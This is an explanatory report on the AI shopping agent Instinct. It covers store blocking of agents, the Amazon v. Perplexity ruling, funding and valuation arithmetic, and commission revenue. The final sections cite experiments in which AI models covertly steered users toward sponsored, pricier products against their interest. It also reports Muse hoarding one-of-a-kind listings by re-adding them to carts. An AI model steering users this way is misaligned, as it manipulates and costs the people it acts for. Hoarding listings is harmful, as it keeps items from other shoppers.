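| Gap | Has a shopping agreement with Meta, but CNBC reports browsing only | Slashdot, Slashdot |
| Sephora, Best Buy | Have agreements that let Muse shop | Slashdot |
| Walmart | Admits approved agents, with a spending limit | International Business Times |
| Shopify stores | Open to agents, including at checkout | Apetrei |
| Delta | Blocks ticket bookings | Slashdot |
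| United | Blocks or limits agents | Slashdot |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data | Slashdot |

Meta's agreements don't help Instinct. With 100,000 users, Instinct also has much less to offer stores in negotiations than Meta does, so it depends more than Muse on stores that admit agents under general rules. Walmart's programme could suit Instinct well if Walmart approves the agent.

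### How a store recognises an agent

An agent can identify itself in its user-agent string, a short line of text that every browser sends with each request to name the software. A store can list the names it doesn't want in robots.txt, a public file of instructions for automated visitors. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon added two of OpenAI's programs to its file, and notes that the file isn't legally binding. A program can ignore the file, but the store can also set its servers to refuse any request that carries a listed name.

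Any program can send an agent's name. Signed requests solve this problem with cryptography. The agent's maker keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. For each request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the store's address and the time. The store checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody who holds the private key. Including the time limits how long an eavesdropper can reuse an old request. The signature doesn't show that the customer agreed to the purchase, so the store needs separate evidence of that.

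If an agent doesn't identify itself, the store has to infer what it is. Most shoppers connect from a home or mobile network, whereas an agent like Instinct, which uses a computer in the cloud, would normally connect from a data centre. Software may also fill in a form instantly, open pages more steadily than most people would, or never move a mouse. Each signal is weak on its own. Someone using their employer's network can appear to be in a data centre, and a blind customer may not use a mouse. Stores therefore usually combine many signals into a score.

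Even a good test for agents will flag many people. Suppose 0.4% of 100,000 visits come from agents, and the store's test catches 95% of agents while wrongly flagging 1% of people. It will flag 380 agents and 996 people, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged visitors will be human. That share falls as agents become more common. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic, although Cheq benefits from making the problem look urgent.

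Because of these false alarms, stores often delay suspicious visitors with a challenge instead of shutting them out. The challenge may be a CAPTCHA or a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, and early testers of Instinct ran into both.

Some stores block shopping agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that sites can mistake an agent for a scraper. In August, the security company Billions Network audited shopping sites and found accidental blocks at some, including Target. A customer whose agent says "the site blocked me" therefore can't tell whether the store has a policy against agents.

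### How an agreed checkout works

The checkout tools that Shopify released on 28 September show how different the process is when a store expects agents. They use WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer an agent a list of actions, so it doesn't have to work out which button to click. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) describes what an agent in the shopper's browser can do with them. A purchase would go roughly like this:

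1. The shopper asks for a product, and the agent finds it and puts it in the cart. Agents could already do this much.
2. The checkout page offers the agent its list of actions and the information that each one requires.
3. The agent reads the order, including the delivery address and the shipping options.
4. If necessary, it asks the page to change the address or shipping option, or to apply a discount code. The store's own software makes the change.
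5. The shopper reviews the order and agrees to it.
6. The agent uses the action that places the order.

The agent can receive the total as data instead of reading it from a picture of the page. A clear answer about whether the order went through should also make mistakes like Muse's double hotel booking less likely.

Shopify says the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration", but News Wire found no documented way for merchants to turn them off. A small shop worried about mistaken orders may have less control over agents than Amazon demands for itself.

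The tools may not help Instinct much yet, because Shopify designed them for agents in the shopper's own browser. Whether Instinct's cloud browser can use them depends on its software, which Spear Street hasn't described.

### Why Amazon and Shopify disagree

Much of Amazon's advertising consists of sponsored listings. Sellers bid for prominent places in the search results and typically pay when a shopper clicks. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable phone charger has little reason to favour a sponsored one, and it won't make impulse purchases.

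Amazon's advertising brought in $68 billion in 2025, around 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Some of this comes from video and other advertising that shopping agents don't threaten. But showing an advertisement costs much less than storing and delivering a parcel, so advertising surely accounts for a larger share of Amazon's profit than of its revenue.

Shopify charges merchants for subscriptions but earns most of its revenue from services connected to their sales, especially payments. In 2024 merchants sold about $292 billion of goods through its software, and these services brought Shopify about $6.5 billion, or 2.2% of those sales. Shopify earns this money whether a person or an agent chose the product. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expects the market to divide, with e-commerce platforms on one side and retailers that sell shoppers' attention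 to advertisers on the other.

Blocking agents can be more profitable for a store that earns money from advertising. Suppose a store makes an average profit of $6 on an order and another $3 from the ads the shopper sees. If it admits an agent, it earns only the $6. If it blocks the agent, it earns $9 from each customer who comes back and shops without one, and nothing from those who go elsewhere. Blocking is more profitable as long as fewer than a third (3/9) of these customers leave. A store with no advertising profit earns less by blocking if even one of them leaves.

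Amazon can reasonably expect to stay below that threshold for now. Many of its customers pay for Prime membership, and few will give it up because Amazon blocks their agent. The calculation would change if people began letting an agent choose the store.

Walmart sells advertising too, which complicates Goswami's distinction. But ads brought in only about $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025, well under 1% of Walmart's revenue. The company also has good reason to attract customers whose agents Amazon turns away.

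Amazon has built its own shopping agents, so it isn't opposed to them as such. The Information describes one feature, Buy for Me, that buys from other companies' sites for Amazon shoppers. Those companies can opt out, but some retailers complained that Amazon had copied their listings and shown outdated product information. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* concludes that the dispute is "almost certainly about control", despite the security reasons that Amazon and eBay give.

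Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company expects to work with outside agents over time if the "value exchange" is right. That sounds like a negotiation over money, because if security were the only obstacle, Amazon could publish its requirements and admit any agent that met them.

Agents still account for little online spending. Bain & Co. estimated in November that they made 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase was worth about half as much as the average purchase. Orders through Meta's Muse seem to be much larger. Zuckerberg said in October that roughly a quarter of Muse's 10 million users were shopping through it, with an average order of $200. If each of those 2.5 million people had placed one order, they would have spent $500 million, compared with total US online sales of $340.2 billion in the second quarter.

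McKinsey estimates that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US retail revenue. That is about two-thirds to three-quarters of current annual US online sales, calculated as four times the second-quarter figure. The estimate is plausible only if it includes many purchases in which an agent helped someone choose but didn't place the order.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a different agent, an optional AI assistant that can shop for users of Perplexity's Comet web browser. The dispute is over whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to access a store that has forbidden it.

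Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar law in California. To win under the federal law, it would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the store. Amazon also objected that Comet's assistant didn't identify itself in the user-agent string, so Amazon couldn't use that string to block it.

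An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks and sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held Power liable for continuing after Facebook had ordered it to stop. The decision allowed a platform to revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

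In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she called the matter a close call. The order would have kept Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it and heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

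The panel overturned the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), depends on how Comet works. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel therefore concluded that the *user* accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to prove its case.

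Smith also urged caution because the law is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, customers who used the assistant might be guilty of helping. The panel also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

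McCarthy (2026), who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and described Comet as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, which appears to be the latest decision. The panel ruled only on the injunction and sent the case back to the district court, so Amazon's lawsuit isn't over.

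Amazon blocked Muse ten days later. The ruling didn't prevent this, because it doesn't require stores to admit anyone. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers. Amazon can also refuse an agent's requests or close a customer's account. A customer's permission may therefore protect an agent's maker from a hacking claim without giving the agent a right to use the store.

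The ruling may also protect Instinct less than it protects Comet. Instinct's browser runs on a cloud computer that Spear Street controls, and that computer contacts the store directly. This looks more like Power Ventures, especially if a store has told the company to stop. Spear Street could reply that the customer still chose the errand and that the cloud computer is also just a tool. Smith limited the decision to the facts about Comet and didn't rule on whether a company with more control over its agent could itself be accessing the store, which leaves either outcome possible.

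### Fraud, returns and wrong orders

Stores have good reasons besides advertising to be wary of agents. They look for logins from unfamiliar devices or places to catch thieves using stolen passwords, and an honest customer's agent running in a data centre can look much like one of those thieves. A store that relaxes its checks to admit agents may also admit criminals, and it often bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent online purchase.

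Agents also make mistakes that can cost stores money. Visa had 22 AI models carry out shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop, and they failed about 43% of the runs. In more than half of the failures, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the customer's requirements, so more than a fifth of all runs ended with a wrong purchase. Real users would catch some of these errors before paying, and Visa's tasks may have been harder than a typical order. Still, when a wrong purchase does go through, the store usually pays for the return.

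Shopping agents can also harm other customers. The RealReal sells secondhand designer goods, often with only one of each item. The Verge found that Muse could hold a listing there by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart, so nobody else could buy it. The RealReal updated its bot system after the report.

The best argument for admitting agents is that stores don't normally object when a customer asks a friend or a human assistant to shop for them. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number. The comparison understates what an agent does, because Safari doesn't choose the product. But that ability to choose makes an agent valuable to customers, since it can compare far more products than they would and doesn't favor the most prominent one. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice". *AI Agents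 Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes growing pressure from shoppers to let agents in.

Amazon's most reasonable demand is that agents identify themselves, because a store can't properly investigate a fraudulent order or warn an agent's maker about a fault without knowing which agent was involved. But Amazon weakened its case by blocking OpenAI's programs, which do identify themselves. Makers have little reason to identify their agents if doing so only makes them easier to block. Walmart offers agents something in return for identifying themselves, and its limits and approvals directly address the risk of a bad order, so Amazon's complete ban seems to go further than security requires.

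Neither approach settles who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing. CNBC reports that some sites have added terms saying they aren't liable for such purchases. Instinct's terms leave disputes to the customer and the seller, so both companies could have disclaimed responsibility. Disputing the charge with the bank may not work, because the customer gave the agent the card and permission to use it. If the store accepts returns, the customer can send the item back. Otherwise the customer may have to bear the loss, though a spending limit like Walmart's would cap it.

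## The funding rounds from August to September 2026

Eight days after Amazon blocked Muse, Spear Street announced its fourth known funding round, the $1 billion Series C. Startups usually label their rounds in order, from seed through Series A, B and C, and often wait a year or more between them. Spear Street went from Series A to Series C in less than two months.

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
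|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Spring 2026 | Not public | $50 million | Conviction led |
| Series A | Early August | $75 million | $500 million | Kleiner Perkins led |
| Series B | 26 August | $250 million | $2.5 billion | Index Ventures and Benchmark co-led |
| Series C | 28 September | $1 billion | $10 billion | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue |

The last two dates are announcement dates, and investors usually agree on a price some time earlier. The figures for the first two rounds are less certain, because *Inget pris, inga intäkter* (Colliander, 2026) takes them from a trade site that credits Forbes.

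### How the rounds add up

The $350 million that news outlets reported in late August was Instinct's total funding up to then, although some headlines made it sound like a single round. Axios (2026) reports a $250 million Series B and $100 million raised before it. SiliconANGLE names Conviction and Greenoaks among the investors who provided the earlier $100 million.

Kleiner Perkins's round accounts for $75 million of that $100 million, which leaves about $25 million for the seed round and anything else. A $25 million seed round at a valuation of $50 million would have given the investors half the company, or a third if the valuation didn't include the new money, whereas seed investors more commonly get between a tenth and a quarter. So either the $100 million is rounded up generously, or there was another investment that the reports don't describe, possibly the one from Greenoaks.

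The Series C brought total funding to $1.35 billion. וייזברג gave the same total and the $10 billion valuation on 2 December, so the company doesn't appear to have announced any financing since September.

### From $2.5 billion to $10 billion

Within days of its report on the computing shortage, The Information published *AI Agent Startup Instinct in Talks for $10 Billion Valuation*, which reported that Sequoia and Benchmark were discussing leading a $1 billion round at that valuation, and that Coatue was also in talks. Le Fil IA published an AI-written French summary of that report, *Instinct, start-up d'agents IA, en discussion pour une valorisation de 10 milliards* (2026), on 16 September.

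On 21 September Colliander warned that the terms could still change, but the amount, the valuation and the three investors were the same a week later. It is slightly unclear who led the round in the end. 龙 says all three firms led it together, while Dotson says only that they joined.

The price therefore rose about fourfold in the 20 days between the Series B announcement and the first reports of the new talks. User growth is the best defence of such a jump. If Instinct really was growing 10% a day, it would have had 6.7 times as many users after 20 days, and investors would have been paying less per user than in August. But the user counts published in October suggest that pace didn't last.

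Meta launched a free rival to Instinct on 8 September. On 24 September a user reported the apparent leak of a stranger's financial document. According to Nexithon Technologies, Shinn replied that the agent had invented the details, and the company pointed to an "active detective system" that checks responses for subtle fabrications before the agent sends or acts on them. Outsiders can't verify that explanation, but the reported leak evidently didn't affect the deal.

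### What share of the company the investors bought

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. Its valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. A post-money valuation includes the cash the investors have just put in, and a pre-money valuation excludes it. Reports of the Series C don't specify whether the $10 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money, though Dotson's wording suggests post-money.

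If the $10 billion valuation is post-money, the investors bought 10% of the company for their $1 billion and valued it at $9 billion before the investment, 3.6 times the August figure. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $10 billion before the investment, four times the August figure, and $11 billion after it, so the investors got 9.1%.

Both comparisons assume that the August valuation was post-money. If it was pre-money, the company was worth $2.75 billion after the $250 million investment, and its valuation then rose to 3.3 or 3.6 times that amount. Constantin (2026) writes in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that the price quadrupled in about four weeks, which is the top of the range of estimates.

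Colliander calculates that the valuation rose 200-fold in about half a year. The first investors' gains on paper were somewhat smaller, because each later round created new shares and reduced their percentage. The estimates below assume that all four valuations are post-money, that the company issued no other shares and that nobody bought more in later rounds. An investor who paid $500,000 for 1% of the company in the seed round would now own 0.69%, worth $69 million, or 138 times the original investment. Kleiner Perkins and anyone who joined it in the Series A would have paid $75 million for 15%. They would now own 12.15%, worth $1.2 billion, or about 16 times what they paid eight weeks earlier.

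By the same arithmetic, Spear Street had good reason to raise so much at once. Selling $1 billion of new shares at the August valuation would have diluted its existing owners by 29% (1/3.5). At the September price, the sale diluted them by about 10%.

### Why this isn't a market price

Spear Street sold about a tenth of itself to a few investors it chose. Anyone who thought the price was too high didn't take part, so the valuation reflects the opinion of the keenest buyers with enough money. On a stock exchange, by contrast, thousands of people can buy or sell a share, and those who think its price is too high can bet against it.

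Sequoia's and Coatue's purchases are better evidence than Benchmark's, because Benchmark already owned shares from the Series B, and a higher price made those look more valuable. Still, Benchmark paid three to four times as much per share as it had a month earlier, so it probably didn't buy only to raise the reported value of its existing shares. It may also have wanted to keep its percentage ownership from shrinking, which venture investors often have a contractual right to do.

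Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. Spear Street's terms aren't public, but in a typical American deal, if another company buys the startup, preferred shareholders can either take back what they paid before common shareholders receive anything, or convert their shares to common shares and split the proceeds with everyone else.

If Spear Street were sold for $2 billion, 80% below its $10 billion valuation, the Series C investors' 10% stake would be worth only $200 million, so they would take back their $1 billion instead. The other shareholders, whose 90% had been worth $9 billion on paper, would divide the remaining $1 billion.

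On these terms, all the investors would recover their money in any sale above about $1.35 billion. They could therefore agree to a $10 billion valuation without being sure that the company was worth that much. The protection is weaker if the company goes public, because preferred shares usually convert to common shares then.

Despite these differences, a headline valuation prices every share as if it were one of the best-protected ones. In a 2020 paper, the finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 American startups, all above $1 billion, were on average 48% above fair value. If Instinct's valuation were overstated by the same percentage, its fair value would be about $6.8 billion, but the terms vary so much between companies that the true figure could be well above or below that.

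### What the money is for

In its announcement, the company described its plans for the money in general terms, saying it would help "bring Instinct to more people and continue building the future of personal AI". The largest expense will very probably be computing power. Colliander reports that the need for it helped drive the round, and that Instinct had sometimes told users it was running at full capacity and might be slow to reply. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had already hinted on its one-page website in August that it planned to buy more computing infrastructure.

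Instinct doesn't need the money for salaries. 虎嗅网 reports that it has 14 employees, who would cost $14 million a year at $1 million each.

One billion dollars also looks like far more than Instinct needed for its existing users' computing, but it makes sense if Spear Street expected to open its waiting list, because the company has to buy computing for the users it expects several months ahead. At the $100 per user per month assumed earlier, the money would serve 100,000 people for more than eight years. If that number grew by 2% a day for 90 days, the same amount would serve the resulting users for about 17 months. At 5% daily growth, it would serve them for a little over five weeks, so Spear Street would still need revenue or a much lower cost per user to grow that fast.

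### The investors' reasons and the objections

The investors have said little about why they paid this price. Dotson's and Nexithon's articles on the announcement quote Shinn but nobody from Sequoia, Benchmark or Coatue. Shinn, who as a founder has an interest in promoting the market, told the podcast that this might be the most exciting software race ever, with a market worth trillions of dollars at the end.

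Nexithon's more specific explanation is that the agent's errands are closely tied to spending decisions, so whoever runs it could control a step that people go through several times a week before buying something. In this view, the investors paid for a chance at that control, regardless of current revenue. This is a plausible account of their thinking, and it fits well with preferred shares, which limit the loss if the company doesn't gain that control.

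There are several reasons to be sceptical of Instinct. The product is free, the company has disclosed no revenue, and Sacra calls it "pre-revenue". Nexithon says the company has published no growth chart and no data on how many users remain after each week or month. Meta also offers a similar agent for free.

Software companies can become very valuable with few employees, so Instinct's small staff is a weak objection to its $10 billion valuation, which works out at about $714 million per employee. WhatsApp had 55 employees in 2014, when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion. Value per user is a better comparison. WhatsApp had about 450 million users, so Facebook paid roughly $42 for each, while investors valued Instinct at about $100,000 for each of its roughly 100,000 users. Someone who trusts Instinct with a credit card and half their errands is surely worth more than someone who sends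 free messages, but not thousands of times more, so nearly all of the valuation depends on users who haven't joined yet.

The team's small size is a more serious worry for users. Fourteen people have to protect the mail, passwords and card numbers of 100,000 users while building the product and finding computing power. The money could pay for a proper security team, though the announcement included no promise of one.

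Colliander also relates the round to the argument over whether AI is a bubble. In the spring the investor Elad Gil had urged AI founders to sell their companies while conditions were still good. Colliander thinks Spear Street instead chose to raise as much as possible while investors were queuing. Both strategies take advantage of high prices while they last. Raising money also leaves the company with cash in reserve if prices fall, although its next investors would then probably insist on a valuation below $10 billion.

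### Other fast rounds in 2026

According to Nexithon, the data company Dealroom put the Series C in the 99th percentile of 1,750 American Series C deals in enterprise software. The ranking is not very informative because Instinct is a consumer product and a $1 billion Series C would rank near the top of almost any list. Three other AI companies that raised or sought about $1 billion in 2026 are a better comparison.

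| Company | Round | New money | Valuation before the new money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct | Series C, September | $1 billion | $9 billion, if the $10 billion is post-money | 10% |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Seed, March | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | 23% |
| David Silver's AI lab | Seed, planned in February | $1 billion | $4 billion | 20% |
| Cognition | May | Over $1 billion | $25 billion or $26 billion | About 4% |

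Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the Paris startup of AI pioneer Yann LeCun, was less than three months old when it raised its seed funding, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Silver, a former Google DeepMind scientist, was seeking similar terms a few weeks earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab*, which cites the Financial Times.

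Instinct's seed investors valued it at $50 million, about a seventieth of AMI's price at the same stage. AMI's backers were paying for a famous scientist and an expensive research programme, whereas most of the increase in Instinct's valuation came after people had started using the product. This makes the $10 billion valuation easier to defend than it first appears, because the Series C investors could at least test the product.

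Cognition, which bought Poke and makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software, is a less flattering comparison. Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025) reported a valuation of $10.2 billion in September 2025, up from $4 billion earlier that year. Cognition then took more than eight months to reach about $25 billion, roughly two and a half times as much, while Instinct's valuation rose faster than that in one month.

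Cognition also had paying customers at both valuations. When it was worth about as much as Instinct is now, it said that Devin's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $73 million that June. By May 2026 the figure for the whole company was about $492 million, according to Particle.news' *Cognition Raises More Than $1 Billion at Reported $25–26 Billion Valuation*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cognition planned to spend the new money on hiring and on broadening the use of its products.

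Investors valued Cognition at a little over 50 times its annualised revenue, which is already a very high price. At the same multiple, Instinct would need annual revenue of nearly $200 million to justify a $10 billion valuation.

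## How a free assistant is meant to make money

Sacra's *Instinct moving from B2C to prosumer* notes that investors' money subsidises the service. In the podcast interview of 28 September, Shinn said that users will go on paying nothing and Instinct will carry no advertisements. Instead, the companies that sell flights, hotel rooms and goods through it will pay a commission, which Instinct does not yet collect.

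### Commissions instead of advertising

Shinn's objection to advertising is about persuasion. 龙 quotes Shinn as saying it would be very dangerous if an Instinct smarter than its user used its intelligence to sell people things they don't want. The worry is reasonable, because an agent that reads somebody's mail may know what they earn, when their lease ends and what they bought last year. According to Z Finance, Shinn also rules out recommendations that sellers bid for, like the sponsored listings in Amazon's search results.

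When the podcast's host cited the saying that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product, Shinn agreed, according to 虎嗅网. But Instinct's users don't pay either, and the saying applies to any business that is paid by someone other than its users, including one that earns its money from commissions.

Commissions have one clear advantage over advertising, which is that Instinct would gain nothing from wasting its users' time. Advertisers typically pay when somebody sees or clicks on an ad, so a company that sells ads gains from keeping people on the screen. A seller pays a commission only after a purchase, and a hotel usually pays only after the guest has stayed, so Instinct would also gain little from selling users something they send back.

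### How the rates compare

Shinn compared the plan to American Express and to Apple Pay, which shoppers use for free, and listed what several other companies charge. The table compares Shinn's figures with rates from the companies' own accounts and fee schedules. The Apple Pay rate instead comes from the US Justice Department's 2024 antitrust complaint against Apple.

| Comparison | Shinn's figure | Published rate | Who pays |
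|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay | None reported | 0.15% of US credit card purchases | The bank that issued the card |
| American Express | None reported | About 2.3% of card spending in 2024 | Shops |
| Shopify | About 2% to 3% | 3.0% of merchants' sales in 2024, including subscriptions | Merchants |
| Amazon | About 10% or more | 8% to 15% for most products, before delivery and advertising | Outside sellers |
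| Apple's App Store | 30% | 30% as standard, 15% for small developers | App developers |
| Boutique hotels | Up to 30% | About 14% of bookings at Booking Holdings in 2024 | Mostly hotels |

The figures for Shopify, Amazon and the App Store are right, but two of the comparisons don't fit Instinct well. Apple Pay is a poor model because shops pay Apple nothing for it. At Apple Pay's 0.15% rate, $1 billion of purchases would bring in only $1.5 million.

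The App Store's 30% commission applies to digital goods and services, such as game upgrades and subscriptions. Apple takes no commission when someone books a hotel room or buys shoes through an iPhone app. A game company can give up 30% of a sale because another copy of its upgrade costs it almost nothing, whereas a shoe shop has to pay for the shoes. The highest rate on Shinn's list therefore applies to very little of what people buy through Instinct.

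Hotels are a better case because a room that stays empty tonight earns nothing, so a small hotel may well give up 30% to fill it. But Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, keeps about half that on average, even though it sends hotels a huge number of guests. Large hotel chains can negotiate lower rates than independent hotels, so 30% is best understood as the top of the range.

The rate Shinn wants is less clear. 虎嗅网 reports that Instinct isn't seeking a cut as high as Apple's, but 龙 quotes Shinn as saying that the company doesn't yet know where it will end up and is aiming for the high end. 龙's version is more convincing because it quotes Shinn directly, although in translation.

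### A billion dollars a year

Shinn also said that users were already spending about $1 billion a year through Instinct, half of it on travel. This figure is transaction volume, also called gross merchandise value, so a $400 hotel booking adds $400 to it even if Spear Street earns nothing from the sale.

The $1 billion in user spending is an annual rate calculated from a shorter period, since the product was only a few months old and most of its users had just joined. It works out to about $83 million a month, or $2.7 million a day.

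When spending is growing fast, the annualised figure depends heavily on the period used to calculate it. Suppose spending grew 10% a day, in line with the number of users, and reached $2.7 million on the last day. Multiplying that day by 365 gives $1 billion. But users would have spent only about $28 million in the last 30 days, which annualises to roughly $350 million. Shinn didn't say which period the company used, or whether it subtracted refunds and cancelled bookings.

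The figure is also high for such a small service. Spread over 100,000 users, it comes to $10,000 each per year. If only the 40% who share a card do the spending, it is $25,000 each, nearly a third of an average American household's total spending. Fewer than 40,000 people probably had a card on file, since many users had joined less than three weeks earlier.

The total may have innocent explanations. Many early users are investors and founders, who fly often and book expensive hotels. 虎嗅网 reports that some small businesses let Instinct handle purchasing, and a single inventory order could cost more than a year of groceries. Instinct's terms restrict it to personal use, according to Sacra, so the company may not be able to rely on this spending. The total may also include purchases that Instinct helped arrange but the user paid for directly. *没有App、14个人、免费用* points out that no outside auditor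 has checked Shinn's figures for card-sharing and retention, and the transaction volume comes from the same interview.

### From spending to revenue

Even if the figure of $1 billion in purchases is accurate, revenue depends on the commission rate, the share of a purchase that the seller pays to whoever brought the buyer. At 2.5%, roughly Shopify's level, Spear Street would earn $25 million a year. At 10% it would earn $100 million, and at 30%, $300 million. The $10 billion valuation is 400, 100 and about 33 times those amounts, respectively.

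A single commission rate is unrealistic because airlines and hotels pay very differently. US airlines used to pay travel agents about 10% of the fare. Delta ended its standard commissions in March 2002, and the other large US airlines soon followed. They still negotiate bonuses with agencies that sell many tickets, but Instinct has little bargaining power with 100,000 users.

Hotels pay commission on bookings, though perhaps not to Instinct. Yueqi Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* describes how a venture capitalist, Yuechen Zhao, asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and the agent offered to fill in the booking form. When an agent books that way, the hotel pays its commission to Booking.com. Instinct could at best join the site's referral programme and receive part of the commission, perhaps 4% of the price. To collect all of it, Spear Street would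 have to sign up hotels itself, which took Booking.com many years and a large sales force.

For other goods, the best guide is OpenAI, which reportedly set a 4% fee for Shopify merchants when it let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Shopifreaks' *Delayed Checkout, Meta AI Shopping, & Google's patent to take your traffic* reports that OpenAI scaled back the feature and that shoppers now pay on the retailer's own app or website.

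The mixed cases below assume that travel spending is split evenly between flights and hotels, since Shinn didn't give a breakdown. Flights pay 1% and everything outside travel pays 4%.

| Case, on $1 billion of purchases | Revenue | $10 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% on everything | $25 million | 400 |
| Mixed, with hotels booked through other travel sites at 4% | $32.5 million | 308 |
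| Mixed, with hotels paying Instinct 15% directly | $60 million | 167 |
| 10% on everything | $100 million | 100 |
| 30% on everything | $300 million | 33 |

The $60 million case is fairly generous, because it assumes that every seller pays something. Landlords, electricity companies and stores that refuse agents won't. Even if every hotel paid 30% and every seller outside travel paid 10%, revenue would be $127.5 million, so the $300 million case is out of reach with the current mix of purchases. At the computing cost of $100 per user per month assumed earlier, serving 100,000 people would cost $120 million a year, twice the revenue in the $60 million case.

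Higher transaction volume could make up for a low rate, and Shinn is clearly counting on it. But a seller also has to believe that the agent brought it business it wouldn't otherwise have had. If a user always stays at Marriott and Instinct books another Marriott, the hotel would have had that guest anyway and has little reason to pay for the booking. Shinn seems aware of this and, according to 虎嗅网, advises established companies to start with a few trials to see whether agents bring in more transactions and more valuable customers.

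This creates a problem for the plan because the more closely Instinct follows its users' habits, the less it has to offer sellers. A hotel, for example, will pay most for a guest who would otherwise have stayed somewhere else.

### Whose side the agent is on

Shinn says that Instinct acts entirely on the user's side, and presents commissions as compatible with that. Suppose a user wants a room in Chicago and two hotels would suit them equally well. One costs $300 and pays a 10% commission, so Spear Street earns $30. The other costs $330 and pays 25%, so Spear Street earns $82.50. The second hotel costs the user $30 more and earns the company $52.50 more. Even if both hotels paid the same percentage, the company would earn more from the more expensive room.

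Payments from sellers could affect the agent's results even if nobody at the company decides to cheat. Engineers constantly test small changes to a product, and if they keep the versions that bring in more revenue, the agent may come to favour sellers that pay well. A hotel that has signed an agreement will probably offer a direct software connection, which is cheaper and more reliable than clicking through a website, so engineers would also have a good technical reason to make the agent try that hotel first.

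The main argument on Shinn's side is that a user who catches the agent doing this may leave. In the $60 million case, an average user brings in $600 a year. Risking that for an extra $52.50 makes sense only if the chance of losing the user is below about 9%. That would be a strong deterrent if users noticed, but they usually wouldn't, because they hand over the booking to avoid comparing hotels, and a user who gets a pleasant room never learns about the cheaper one.

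Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when an AI model steers them toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, through either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave those books better placement, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than chance. When the AI model promoted them, 61.2% did, and the vast majority of participants didn't detect the steering. Nobody was spending their own money, and people might be more careful with a $330 hotel room. But the participants made the final choice themselves, which an Instinct user may not do.

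*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu and colleagues, tested what AI models do when a company's commercial interests conflict with the customer's. Most of the models favored the company in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted the customer's purchase in 94%. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

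The bias in those two experiments came from the commercial incentives the researchers introduced, and models don't necessarily prefer sellers who pay. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store and randomly varied the position, price and labels of its products. The shopping agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored", though they favoured those the store itself endorsed. Spear Street could therefore avoid much of the problem by never giving the model that chooses a hotel information about what the hotel pays. The company would also have to stop choosing product changes by how much commission they bring in, which is harder to promise and almost impossible for outsiders to check.

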